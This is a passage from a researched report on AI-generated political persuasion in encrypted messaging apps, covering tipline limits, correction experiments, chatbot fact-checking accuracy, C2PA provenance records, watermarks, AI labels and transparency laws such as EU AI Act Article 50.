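The share has since risen steeply. In *BOOM Annual Report 2025* (Chowdhury, 2026), the Indian fact-checker BOOM reports that AI-generated content accounted for 219 of its 1,067 fact-checks in 2025, or 20.5 percent, up from 108, or 8.35 percent, in 2024. A small part of the rise in share came from BOOM publishing fewer fact-checks overall, but the number of AI items still doubled. Lupa's share in Brazil rose even more steeply over the same two years. By March 2026, nearly one in three debunked claims involved AI-generated or AI-manipulated content, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo update* (2026).

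Much of the increase at BOOM was not political persuasion. BOOM classed 78 of the 219 items as "AI slop", such as pictures of celebrities at a Hindu festival and videos of tiger attacks. Another 45 were deepfakes of prominent Indians, many showing military leaders making false admissions about the May 2025 conflict with Pakistan. Nine of BOOM's 77 fact-checks about the Bihar state election dealt with deepfakes of political leaders.

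Like Lupa's figures, these cover only what fact-checkers chose to publish, but they show how the work is changing. Fact-checkers can often expose an old photograph by finding the original, but they can't do this with a newly generated video because no original exists.

### Which messages a tipline will miss

A simple calculation shows which kinds of AI persuasion a tipline can find. If each viewer has the same chance p of submitting an item and n people see it, then:

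chance of at least one tip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one in 10,000 people who see a message submits it to the tipline. A video seen by 50,000 people then has about a 99 percent chance of reaching the tipline. The chance is about 0.5 percent for a message seen by 50 people and 0.01 percent for a message written for a single voter.

Suppose a campaign replaces the video with 1,000 different messages, each seen by 50 people. The total audience is still 50,000, so the tipline can still expect about five tips. But they will probably concern five different messages, and fact-checkers will never see the other 995. If the messages reword one claim, fact-checkers may be able to use embeddings to link the five tips and discover the campaign. If each message makes its own argument, the tips will look unrelated and unimportant.

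Fact-checkers also tend to prioritise items that many people submit. If they only investigate after five tips, the probability that they investigate the video seen by 50,000 people falls from 99 to about 56 percent. They can avoid waiting for more tips by prioritising messages with WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" label, which the Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es found useful, but this also favours mass-shared items over messages written for one person.

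Even a mass-shared message takes time to get its first tip. If one in 10,000 viewers submits a tip, about 6,900 people have to see the message before there is a 50% chance that anyone has submitted it.

Viewers are not equally likely to submit what they see, because they have to know the tipline exists and doubt the message enough to ask. Convincing AI content reduces that doubt. If only one viewer in 100,000 is suspicious enough to submit the video, the chance of a tip about it drops from 99 to 39 percent. So a tipline may be best at finding crude fakes, where it is least needed. People who use languages the tipline doesn't advertise in also submit less. PROTO promoted Checkpoint mainly in Hindi and English, and 82 percent of the distinct texts with checkable claims were in those languages.

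Supporters have even less reason to ask about a message. Tech Policy Press reports that BJP volunteers in Rajasthan received WhatsApp videos in which a party leader, with a cloned voice and matching lip movements, addressed each of them by name. A volunteer who is pleased to receive such a greeting is unlikely to forward it to a fact-checker.

A tipline is also of little help when a persuasive message is accurate. Even the most persuasive AI models in the British experiments made mostly accurate claims. Confirming that a claim is true doesn't tell the user whether a machine wrote it. The Deepfakes Analysis Unit assesses whether content is synthetic, but it accepts only audio and video. Someone chatting with an undercover bot may not suspect anything, or may have no single message worth submitting.

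### False tips

A campaign can also flood the tipline with messages. Checkpoint received about 1,300 messages a day on average, so a hundred accounts sending 13 messages a day each would have doubled its workload. In 2019, copies of the same message would have been easy to group. An AI system can now word each tip differently and include a plausible claim, so a person has to look at every one.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest making users click through menus and limiting the number of requests per person. The limit would make an attacker pay for more accounts, but WhatsApp may not notice them, because each one messages only a single number that routinely receives messages from strangers. A tipline could answer known users first, but new users would then wait longer during an election, when many people try the service for the first time.

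Attackers can also send violent or explicit images to distress the staff. The software that Checkpoint used now covers potentially explicit pictures until someone chooses to view them. A forger might submit a deepfake before releasing it to see whether the experts can detect it, though this would give the experts a copy in advance.

### Other people in the forwarded chat

Like WhatsApp's report button, a tipline receives only what users choose to send, but a tip can contain information about people who never agreed to share it. A screenshot may show their names, phone numbers and the rest of the conversation. A voice message may contain a relative's voice. To get help with a suspected chatbot, a user might have to send most of the conversation, including private things they told it.

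A tipline gives the fact-checking organisation the message's content, the user's phone number and what the user found suspicious. A government that obtained those records could find out who had received a leaked recording of a minister. To limit this risk, an organisation can delete phone numbers after replying and remove other people's details from images before storing them. The researchers who studied the 2019 and 2021 tiplines received only anonymous codes for users, and Kazemi's team did not release the text of the messages.

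A tipline cannot search messages that nobody submits, so the greater risk is how people use the material it collects. Kazemi and colleagues propose using hashes from tiplines to recognise known misinformation on users' phones, which would apply fact-checkers' decisions to people who had never contacted a tipline.

### Who pays for the answers

Technology companies have funded much of this work. WhatsApp commissioned Checkpoint, the Google News Initiative supported Project Shakti according to GIJN, and Meta supports the Deepfakes Analysis Unit according to the unit's *Who are we?* page. This gives the owner of an encrypted app some influence over whether its users can get a fact-check. Meta has since announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programmes for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, as Shahi and Hale note. An organisation that loses that income has fewer people to answer tips,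 although the decision does not directly close any WhatsApp tipline.

In Europe, fact-checkers are asking for public money instead. *The Great Retreat* (2026), by the European fact-checkers' network EFCSN, recommends drawing on the European Democracy Shield, an EU programme to protect democracy, and on the EU's next long-term budget. In March 2026, EU DisinfoLab still described sustainable funding for such independent work as unresolved. Public funding would make tiplines less dependent on Meta and Google, but people who suspect their government of lying may be less likely to trust a tipline it pays for. European funds would also probably do little for tiplines in India and Brazil, two of WhatsApp's largest markets.

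## Getting corrections to the people who saw the message

A tipline sends its verdict to the people who asked for one. Most people who saw the message never asked, and neither WhatsApp nor the fact-checker knows who they are. A correction can reach them only if they subscribe to a service that sends it, somebody else in the chat posts it, or they ask an AI assistant.

### Messages from a trusted sender

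Kubatana, a Zimbabwean organisation that shares news about civil and human rights, had about 27,000 WhatsApp subscribers in 2020, divided among 133 broadcast lists. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) describes a two-week experiment on these lists at the start of the country's coronavirus lockdown. Each week, Kubatana sent a short message to a random half of the lists on Monday and to the other half on Saturday. The first message explained how the virus spreads, and the second debunked a viral rumour about fake cures. Each Thursday, all subscribers received a survey, so the researchers could compare those who had already received the message with those who had not.

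Those who had received it answered about 7 percentage points more of the factual questions correctly, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers also wanted to know whether people were obeying the lockdown, but respondents might have lied about that. They therefore gave some respondents a list of four harmless activities and others the same list plus a visit to friends or family. Everyone reported only how many of the activities they had done, not which ones. Then:

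share who went visiting = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

This was 37 percent among people still waiting for the message and 7 percent among those who had received it. A 30-point drop is large for one WhatsApp message, and the estimate is very imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.47 for the 7 percent figure implies a standard error of about 10 points. If the 37 percent figure is about as uncertain, the true drop could be from roughly 3 to 57 points. The effect on knowledge is better established, though the survey came only three days after the message.

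Only 2 percent of subscribers answered the first survey and 1 percent the second, and all of them had chosen to hear from Kubatana. Bowles and colleagues warn against applying the results to other Zimbabweans. Kubatana's lists also covered at most about 0.5 percent of the country's WhatsApp users, who numbered at least 5.2 million by a 2017 estimate. If its subscribers were as likely as anyone else to have seen a rumour, a correction sent to all of them would reach about one in 190 of the people who saw the rumour.

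Sending more corrections does not obviously solve this. The experiment tripled the number of messages Kubatana sent each week. Four people unsubscribed, which was unusual for the organisation, and half as many people answered the second survey as the first.

### Six months of fact-checks

A longer experiment in South Africa tested whether regular fact-checks make people better at judging claims that nobody has checked for them. The study recruited 8,947 people through Facebook advertisements between October 2020 and September 2021, and 4,543 completed the final survey. Africa Check, a fact-checking organisation, sent participants three fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months, about 39 in total. Some received a one-sentence verdict on each claim with a link to the full article. Others received a podcast of six to eight minutes, a shorter version, or a version whose presenters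 sympathised with people who had been fooled. A control group received nothing.

Most of those who received fact-checks could also earn money by answering monthly quizzes about them. Compared with the control group, this paid group showed the following differences after six months:

| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent fact-checks | +0.41 |
| Telling true from false in stories Africa Check had not covered | +0.06 |
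| Scepticism about conspiracy theories it had not covered | +0.11 |
| Trust in social media other than WhatsApp | −0.08 |
| How often people checked claims themselves | no detectable effect |
| Sharing content from social media | −0.11, for the text and the sympathetic podcast only |
| Favourable views of the government | +0.06 |

People learned what the fact-checks said, answering half of the questions about them correctly, compared with 40 percent in the control group. Much less of this learning carried over to new claims. An effect of 0.06 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 52nd percentile. The sharing result relies on people's reports of their own habits, which may differ from what they do.

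For AI-generated persuasion, the small general effect may matter more than the large specific one. A service that sends six verdicts a month can address a deepfake that half the country has seen, but it can do very little about a thousand AI-written rumours with fifty readers each. A broadcast about any one of those rumours would mostly introduce it to people who had never heard it. Subscribers can rely only on whatever general scepticism they have picked up to resist them.

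The one-line text worked at least as well as the podcasts, although people clicked on only about 11 percent of the links in it. Fact-checkers should therefore put the verdict in the message itself, especially where mobile data is expensive.

Many of the false claims accused the government of corruption or incompetence, so debunking them made the government look better, and participants also became somewhat more willing to vote for the party in power. Africa Check had good reason to correct those claims, but a less independent organisation could produce the same effect by checking only the opposition's claims, even if all its verdicts were accurate.

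### Who reads fact-checks

Participants who were not paid to follow the fact-checks gave them less attention and hardly improved at telling true from false. They had volunteered for a study about misinformation, so the general public would probably be even less interested. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) notes in its review of earlier research that few people seek out fact-checks on their own. Paid participants were more likely to sign up for further fact-checks after the payments stopped, so offering phone credit for the first few months might create a lasting audience. But somebody would have to pay for it, and the people who most enjoy a political party's rumours may still decline.

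In the South African experiment, participants became more doubtful of false stories but not of true ones, and their trust in radio and television did not fall significantly. These results are mostly evidence against the common worry that regular debunking teaches people to doubt everything, including honest news. However, the fact-checks were mainly about false claims. Six months of being told that realistic videos were fake might do more damage to people's trust in real ones, and the experiment cannot rule that out.

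### A reply from someone in the group

A group member who replies to a false message has an advantage over any fact-checker, because the reply goes to everyone in the group who received the message and can arrive within a minute. But if the same video is posted in 500 groups, someone in each group has to be willing to contradict it. And when a bot messages a voter privately, nobody else sees the message and can object.

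*"I Don't Think That's True, Bro!" Social Corrections of Misinformation in India* (Badrinathan and Chauchard, 2023) tested such replies in an online experiment with 5,100 people in India. Replies from other users substantially lowered belief in the false claims. According to ThePrint, an offhand doubt like the one in the title worked about as well as a correction based on a credible fact-check. The article suggests that WhatsApp could add a simple option for expressing doubt.

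Altay and colleagues found much weaker effects. In March 2021 they showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom nine real Facebook posts about Covid-19, six of them false. Under four of the false posts, some participants saw a short comment saying the post was wrong, and others saw the comment with a preview of a news organisation's fact-check. Participants rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 3. In India, the comment alone lowered the rating by 0.08 points and the comment with the fact-check lowered it by 0.16, but only the second effect was statistically significant. Neither version had a significant effect on belief or sharing in Brazil or the United Kingdom.

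British participants' ratings had little room to fall. Their average without a correction works out at about 0.85, below "not very accurate", compared with about 1.5 in India. The comments were also brief, came from strangers on Facebook, and contained links that participants couldn't open. Neither experiment tested a correction from someone the participant knew. A relative might be more convincing, so the effect in a family group could be larger than in either experiment.

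The sender's identity matters for some rumours. *Social proximity and misinformation* (Armand, 2022) describes a field experiment among slum residents in two Indian cities with tensions between Hindus and Muslims. Accurate health messages encouraged sensible precautions whether or not the sender appeared to share the recipient's religion. But they reduced belief in misinformation tied to the recipient's own religious group only if the sender also belonged to that group. For a rumour about a rival religion, a local volunteer may therefore be a better messenger than a national fact-checker.

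If an unsupported doubt works as well as evidence, it should also work against true claims. Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues (2025) tested this in Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, with more than 170,000 observations. Corrections made false news less believable, but mistaken corrections could do the same to true news. This is a particular problem for AI-generated content, because anyone can dismiss an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, as the BJP did with the video of Amit Shah, which had been edited without AI. A button for expressing doubt would make it easier for organised supporters to do this. The button would be safer if it linked to a fact-check where one exists, even though the link itself seems to make the doubt little more persuasive.

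### Teaching people before they see the message

Training people to identify misinformation avoids the problem of delivering corrections, since they can use what they have learned in every chat. Badrinathan (2021), in *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, tested an hour of this training during India's 2019 election. Interviewers met people in person, discussed corrections with them and explained why and how to verify what they receive. Among the 1,224 participants, the training did not significantly improve the ability to identify misinformation on average. Supporters of the ruling BJP who received the training became worse at judging stories that suited their side.

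A much longer course did better. *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 13,500 students in 583 villages in the Indian state of Bihar, testing a four-month course on health misinformation taught with a government agency. The course improved students' ability to tell true from false information. Its length probably helped, and the students' age and the subject may have too, since few schoolchildren have party loyalties that would affect how they judge a medical claim. Neither course was designed for realistic AI-generated video, and advice about spotting visual flaws would go out of date as generators improve.

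### An AI system as the corrector

AI's persuasive ability can also be used to correct false beliefs. In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. After three rounds of conversation, belief in the theory had fallen by about 20 percent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Unlike a broadcast to 27,000 people, a chatbot can respond to each person's reasons for believing. But the participants had agreed to the conversation as part of a paid study, while believers using a messenger would have to start it themselves. The experiment on economic misconceptions also found that people who suspect the chatbot of political bias are harder to correct.

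AI can also write warnings about rumours before the rumours spread. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings as articles and as chatbot conversations. Articles would suit a WhatsApp service better, because a fact-checker can read an article once before sending it to everyone but cannot check each conversation in advance.

Whether an assistant should correct people depends on how often it is right. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tested this by giving six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar subjects. The claims came from the social media accounts of people who deny election results. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse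 the claims, even when pressed. However, they got some details wrong. For example, Claude correctly explained why one bribed election worker could not rig a vote, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

The results for AI-made media were much worse. The researchers used chatbots and other AI tools to create fake election material, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. They then asked chatbots whether the items were authentic. Most got it wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. The researchers tried again in October, after a California law began requiring digital labels in AI-generated images. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots still failed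 because they weren't looking for the labels.

An assistant is most reliable with old rumours in text and least reliable with new deepfakes, which worry election officials most. A wrong answer about a deepfake can do more harm than no answer. If a woman asks whether a message in a minister's cloned voice is real and the assistant says it is, she may forward it with more confidence.

Other tests of text claims had similar results, though accuracy varied somewhat. In ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4 percent of the time, but Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22 percent of them, and Google's Gemini to 18 percent. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and all of them rejected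 the premise.

Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study that found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections. These results are compatible, since an answer can reject a conspiracy theory and still get a detail wrong, as Claude's did. Such errors matter when a voter wants to know which documents to bring.

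The monastery test also took place about two months after the attack, when fact-checks of the claim already existed. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a fact-checker's work to millions of people, but in the first hours of a rumour there may be no fact-check for it to find. To provide a verdict sooner, it would have to investigate the claim itself.

### Bots that join the group

All of these tests took place outside private messengers. The closest practical example of correcting people inside group chats is Auntie Meiyu, a bot that users of the messaging app LINE in Taiwan have been able to add to their groups. It compares members' messages with Cofacts, a database of fact-checks written by volunteers, and replies in the group when it finds a match.

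This way, a correction can arrive without anyone first doubting the message or having to contradict a relative in front of the family group. However, it works by matching messages to existing fact-checks, like the software behind a tipline, so it can answer only rumours that someone has already checked. A language model could attempt new ones, but with the error rates above it would sometimes call a true story false, and people would probably remove it from the group after a few such mistakes.

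WhatsApp groups can already consult Meta AI, but only if a member asks it. This makes it less intrusive than Auntie Meiyu, but it also means that a group in which everyone believes the rumour will never get a correction.

### When there is nothing false to correct

Every method described so far depends on the message containing a falsehood, but political persuasion often doesn't need one. Carney (2023) randomly invited people in Tamil Nadu, India, to join WhatsApp groups run by political parties in the month before a large state election (described in Carney's *How does social media influence democracy?*). Those who joined learned more about politics and became better at telling true news from false, but this did not stop them from moving towards the party whose group they had joined. The shift came mainly from people who had started out indifferent between the parties.

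An AI system can do the same with more facts. Even the most persuasive models in the British experiments made mostly accurate claims, so a fact-checker who corrected the false ones would still leave many true statements, all chosen to support one side. If a chatbot tells a farmer about four things the government has done for farmers and omits the two subsidies it cut, a fact-checker would have to rate each statement true, which may even strengthen the message.

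An assistant could supply the information missing from such a message if the farmer asked what the argument left out. But deciding which omissions are relevant is a political judgement, much more so than deciding whether a photograph is old. An assistant that made this judgement for hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users would have considerable political influence, and Meta would control it. A more defensible approach would be for the assistant to present the best arguments on both sides when someone asks, and to show its sources, though this would only help if the farmer wanted to hear the other side.

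### What the corrector learns

A correction from a group member doesn't reduce anyone's privacy, because nothing leaves the chat. When someone subscribes to a correction service, the sender learns their phone number and that they are interested in the service. That can be dangerous when the sender is a human-rights organisation in an authoritarian country. Kubatana therefore sent the messages and surveys itself and did not share information about its broadcast lists with the researchers. Subscribers can leave at any time, and the sender cannot use the service to inspect their other chats.

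When someone asks an AI assistant about a message, the company that runs the assistant receives both the message and the question. The question can reveal more than the message did, such as which party's claims the person doubts, and a long conversation about a conspiracy theory reveals a good deal about the person who believes it. The user can choose not to ask, but as with a tipline, the person who wrote the message has no say in whether it is shared.

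A bot that checks everything in a group is a much greater intrusion. It receives every message, including those about illness or money, and a single member who adds it exposes all the others, who can only object or leave. Its operator could start searching for other content without visibly changing how the bot behaves. Limiting the bot to messages that members deliberately send it would remove most of this risk, but it could not then correct a rumour that nobody in the group doubts.

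## Attaching provenance signals and showing them in the chat

A provenance signal is information attached to or embedded in a file that records how the file was made or edited. The company whose software generates a picture or recording can add this signal when the file is created, whereas fact-checkers and chatbots have to work out afterwards whether AI made it. A phone can read the signal after decryption, so the messaging company never needs to see the file. Making a thousand different videos can help a campaign evade software that looks for copies, but it doesn't help against provenance signals, because each file carries its own. The main practical problem is that messengers often destroy one common kind of signal when they compress a file.

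### A signed record inside the file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which drew on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, publishes the main standard for signed records. Companies show these records to users as "Content Credentials". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit, a manifest, as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI.

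Suppose someone asks an image generator for a picture of a minister in handcuffs. The generator writes a manifest stating that AI made the picture. It then calculates a hash of the picture data and adds it to the manifest. The hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single pixel. The generator signs the manifest with a secret key and attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to the company behind the generator. The recipient's software recalculates the hash from the picture it received, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the public key to check the signature.

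If both checks succeed, the recipient knows that the certificate's holder signed the record and that the picture has not changed since. The record could still be misleading. For example, a camera that signs its photographs will correctly sign a photograph of a fake picture on a screen. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the specifications are inadequate even for establishing where a file came from.

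This hash is much stricter than the perceptual hashes that tiplines use, which stay similar after compression. If a messenger compressed the picture and copied the old manifest into the new file, the hashes would no longer match. To keep the record valid, the app would have to add a new signed manifest that lists the compression.

### A pattern in the pixels

An invisible watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. Google's SynthID changes a picture in small ways that people cannot see but a matching detector can find, even after someone crops, compresses or screenshots it, as PPC Land explains. Detecting the watermark also identifies the system that applied it, whereas a classifier can only guess from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. *SynthID-Image* (2025) tested the watermark against a wide range of image changes and reported that it was more robust than earlier methods.

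The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell that still had a detectable watermark after people had screenshotted it and shared it on several platforms. This is only one image, but pictures that reach a family group chat have usually been through roughly the same handling.

Google had watermarked over 20 billion items with SynthID by the time it opened SynthID checks to all Gemini app users, according to its *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026. The detector can't detect images from companies that don't use the watermark, or from open models run without one.

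Checking for the watermark has been less reliable than the watermark itself. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini three times about a doctored photograph the White House had posted. The first answer was that the picture showed signs of Google's AI tools, the second that it was authentic, and the third that Google's AI had not made it. In July, Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID Detector Confuses Results Within Same Chat* (2026) showed that Gemini could miss the watermark in a video if the user had first asked about an image without one. Lead Stories suspects that the chatbot mixes up the detector's results and recommends a new chat for each file. A separate tool that only displays the detector's result, like the one OpenAI offers, should avoid this problem.

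### A label from the sender

A sender can also add a label by hand. In August 2026, WhatsApp began offering this option to some channel administrators who are beta testers. *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (WABetaInfo, 2026) explains that an administrator holds down a post and chooses "Add AI content label". Followers then see "AI content" in the corner of the post without tapping anything, and the administrator cannot remove it. The label covers media made or edited with any company's AI tool, even if the edits are minor.

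WhatsApp may also apply the label automatically, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp launches AI content label for channels on iOS* (2026). The feature is for channels, not private chats. The label is not part of the picture, so it is lost when a follower saves the picture and sends it to a family group.

A dishonest administrator can leave the label off unless WhatsApp itself detects the AI content. Honest administrators may add it to a holiday greeting or to a photograph after correcting its colours with AI. If all the Uttar Pradesh images from 2024 had carried labels, fewer than 4% of the labels would have been on explicitly political pictures. People who see the label mostly on greetings may stop paying attention to it.

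### From the generator to the family group

Many pictures lose their signed record before they reach a messenger. The AI Incident Database describes a Washington Post test in which all eight social platforms tested removed the Content Credentials from an uploaded AI video. Only YouTube added a warning, which it hid in the video's description. So a video that someone shares from one of these platforms to WhatsApp has probably already lost its credentials.

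Whether a file's metadata survives sending depends on the app and on how the sender attaches the file. The available tests, mostly from software vendors, looked at ordinary photo metadata such as the location and camera model. They broadly agree about the three main encrypted messengers. TraceMute reports that iMessage keeps the original metadata, and that WhatsApp drops most of it when it compresses a photo but keeps all of it when the user sends the picture as a file. GoWin Tools reports that Signal removes metadata on the sender's phone, even from pictures sent as files. The tests disagree about Telegram. *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?* reports that it keeps metadata, while TraceMute and GoWin Tools report that it removes metadata from pictures sent as photos.

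A C2PA manifest is in the same file as the ordinary metadata, so it probably meets the same fate. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* does list WhatsApp among the services that remove C2PA data, but it advises readers to test each upload method themselves. On this evidence, the likely outcomes are:

| What happens to the picture | Signed C2PA record | Invisible watermark |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp sends it as a photo | Probably lost | Probably survives |
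| WhatsApp sends it as a file | Probably survives | Survives |
| Signal sends it | Probably lost | Probably survives |
| iMessage sends it | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Someone forwards it within the app | Probably no further loss | Probably no further loss |
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Often survives |

The forwarding row is an inference from how WhatsApp works. WhatsApp keeps encrypted media on its servers partly so that people can forward it, so there is little need for the phone to compress the file again. Most people send pictures as photos because that is the obvious option, so the signed record will usually be missing in ordinary WhatsApp chats.

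A watermark can help with this by pointing to a copy of the manifest that the generator's company keeps online. The recipient's software finds the watermark, looks up the manifest and displays it. This works after the picture has been compressed, but the company can learn that someone is checking that picture.

People can remove or damage every kind of mark, and someone who wants to deceive voters can choose a generator that adds none. Marks therefore work best when no one is trying to hide the content's origin, as with the many people who forward an AI picture without knowing that it is one.

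### Showing the record in Google Messages

Google Messages now shows Content Credentials in the chat. *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that users can press and hold a picture, video or recording, tap "Info" and scroll to "How this was made". This section may show that the file came from a camera, was edited with AI, or "may have" been edited with AI. The feature works only in the Android app. It cannot show anything for files without credentials, and Sood warns that such files are not necessarily authentic.

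Sending a picture's provenance record inside the message is a sensible way to combine provenance with encryption, because the recipient's phone can read the record after decrypting the message. But a recipient has to suspect the picture before looking at its details. An automatic label would also reach people who don't suspect it.

Apple may add a different feature for photographs. PetaPixel's *Apple Seems to Be Making an iPhone Photo Authentication Feature* (2026) reports that a test version of iOS 27 contains references to sending an image and its sensor data to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers to authenticate an iPhone photo. This could help someone prove that a genuine photo is not a deepfake, but it would not mark AI-generated pictures. It is unclear whether iMessage would show the result.

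Few files on the web have credentials yet. By July 2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* had found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 percent). Recipients should therefore not expect every genuine photograph to have one, even though Leica sold the first consumer camera with the technology in October 2023. The figure does not measure how many AI images have a mark, because most of the images were presumably not AI-generated.

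Social platforms can read what users post, but they still miss many provenance marks. In its first audit, Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a second audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 percent, while Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

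Companies also use different formats. Meta AI marks its images with an ordinary metadata field. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* found that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these marks, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. To display such marks, an encrypted messenger would have to check for several formats on the phone.

### How many viewings a mark informs

A mark informs someone only if the generator adds it, it survives until the file arrives, and the recipient looks at it:

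informed share = share marked × share of marks that survive × share of recipients who look

If 60 percent of AI files have marks, half of the marks survive and 10 percent of recipients look, then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.03. Only about 3 percent of viewings of AI files are informed. The numbers are illustrative, but they show where an improvement would help most:

| Change | Informed viewings |
|---|---|
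| None | 3% |
| Generators mark 90% of files | 4.5% |
| Every mark survives | 6% |
| An automatic label that 90% of recipients notice | 27% |

Automatic display would help nine times as many people in this example, and the messaging company can introduce it without the AI companies' help. It would do nothing about the 70 percent of AI files that arrive without a mark. If a campaign deliberately uses a generator that doesn't mark its files, the first number in the formula is zero, which makes the result zero.

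A missing mark is weak evidence that a file is genuine. Suppose one image in a hundred is AI-generated and 30 percent of those arrive with a readable mark. Out of 10,000 images, 9,970 would have no mark, and 70 of those would be AI-generated. An unmarked image would then have a 0.7 percent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 1 percent before the check. If a suspicious video had a 50 percent chance of being AI-generated, a missing mark would lower that only to about 41 percent.

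*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter people from removing metadata, software would have to treat a missing record as suspicious. Genuine content would then need records too. That is unrealistic on WhatsApp, where compression probably removes the record from nearly every ordinary photo and people often send pictures taken with old phones.

### Whether AI labels change minds

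Even a label that everyone notices may not make a message less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on attitudes, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

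Labels had more effect on news headlines. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, studied 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. An AI label made headlines seem less accurate and people less willing to share them, even when the headline was true or written by a person. The effect was only about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. The two studies' results may differ because a policy message contains arguments that readers can judge, while a headline gives them little to judge except its source.

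Deepfake videos can influence people even after a warning. In three experiments reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning. A voter may likewise remember what a minister seemed to say but forget that the voice was cloned.

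Labels on some files may also make people trust the others more. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook et al., 2020) found that when some false headlines had a fact-checking warning, people were more inclined to believe false headlines without one. AI labels could well do the same, because people may assume that the app has checked everything. Suppose 30 of 100 fakes have a visible label that lowers belief by 10 points. A rise of just over 4 points in belief in each of the other 70 would cancel the benefit.

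None of these experiments took place in a private chat between people who know each other, where trust in the sender could make a label matter even less. The evidence supports using AI labels to tell people where content came from, but only weakly supports using them to protect people from persuasion. A messaging app that uses labels should at least explain that unlabelled files may also be AI-generated.

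### What the law requires

European, Indian and Californian laws now require some AI companies to mark what their systems produce. They reach encrypted chats mainly through the companies and campaigns that make the content, and place fewer duties on the messenger that carries it:

| Law | Who has to mark or label | Does it reach private encrypted chats? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers, and organisations that use AI for deepfakes | Yes for makers; no duty on a service that only transmits files |
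| India's 2026 amendment to its IT rules | AI tools and large platforms | Tools' marks can arrive in chats; the platform duty appears to cover only public content |
| California's SB 942 and AB 853 | Large AI providers now, large platforms from 2027 | Possibly, from 1 January 2027 |

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the duties it imposes. Providers of generative AI, including open-source systems, have to mark images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable form. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes have to disclose this to viewers. A political party therefore has to label its deepfake even if it distributes it through WhatsApp, and so does a party worker acting under its authority. But someone who makes a deepfake in a purely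 personal capacity does not have to label it, even if they post it on social media.

Services that only transmit other people's AI content are outside these duties, although the Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks. A messaging service that removes a signed record while compressing a photo therefore does not appear to breach Article 50. The voluntary code of practice of 10 June 2026 gives AI companies practical steps for complying with the article. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for demonstrating compliance, but because it is voluntary, it does not oblige messaging services to preserve marks.

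Article 50 applies to conversational persuasion because it requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI. The Commission says AI agents should also disclose on whose behalf they are acting. An organisation that develops its own chatbot and uses it under its own name counts as a provider too. But Article 50's duty does not apply if a volunteer reads each AI-written reply and sends it personally, because the recipient is not interacting directly with the AI. A covert operation will probably ignore the rule, and a regulator cannot see the chat unless the recipient reports it.

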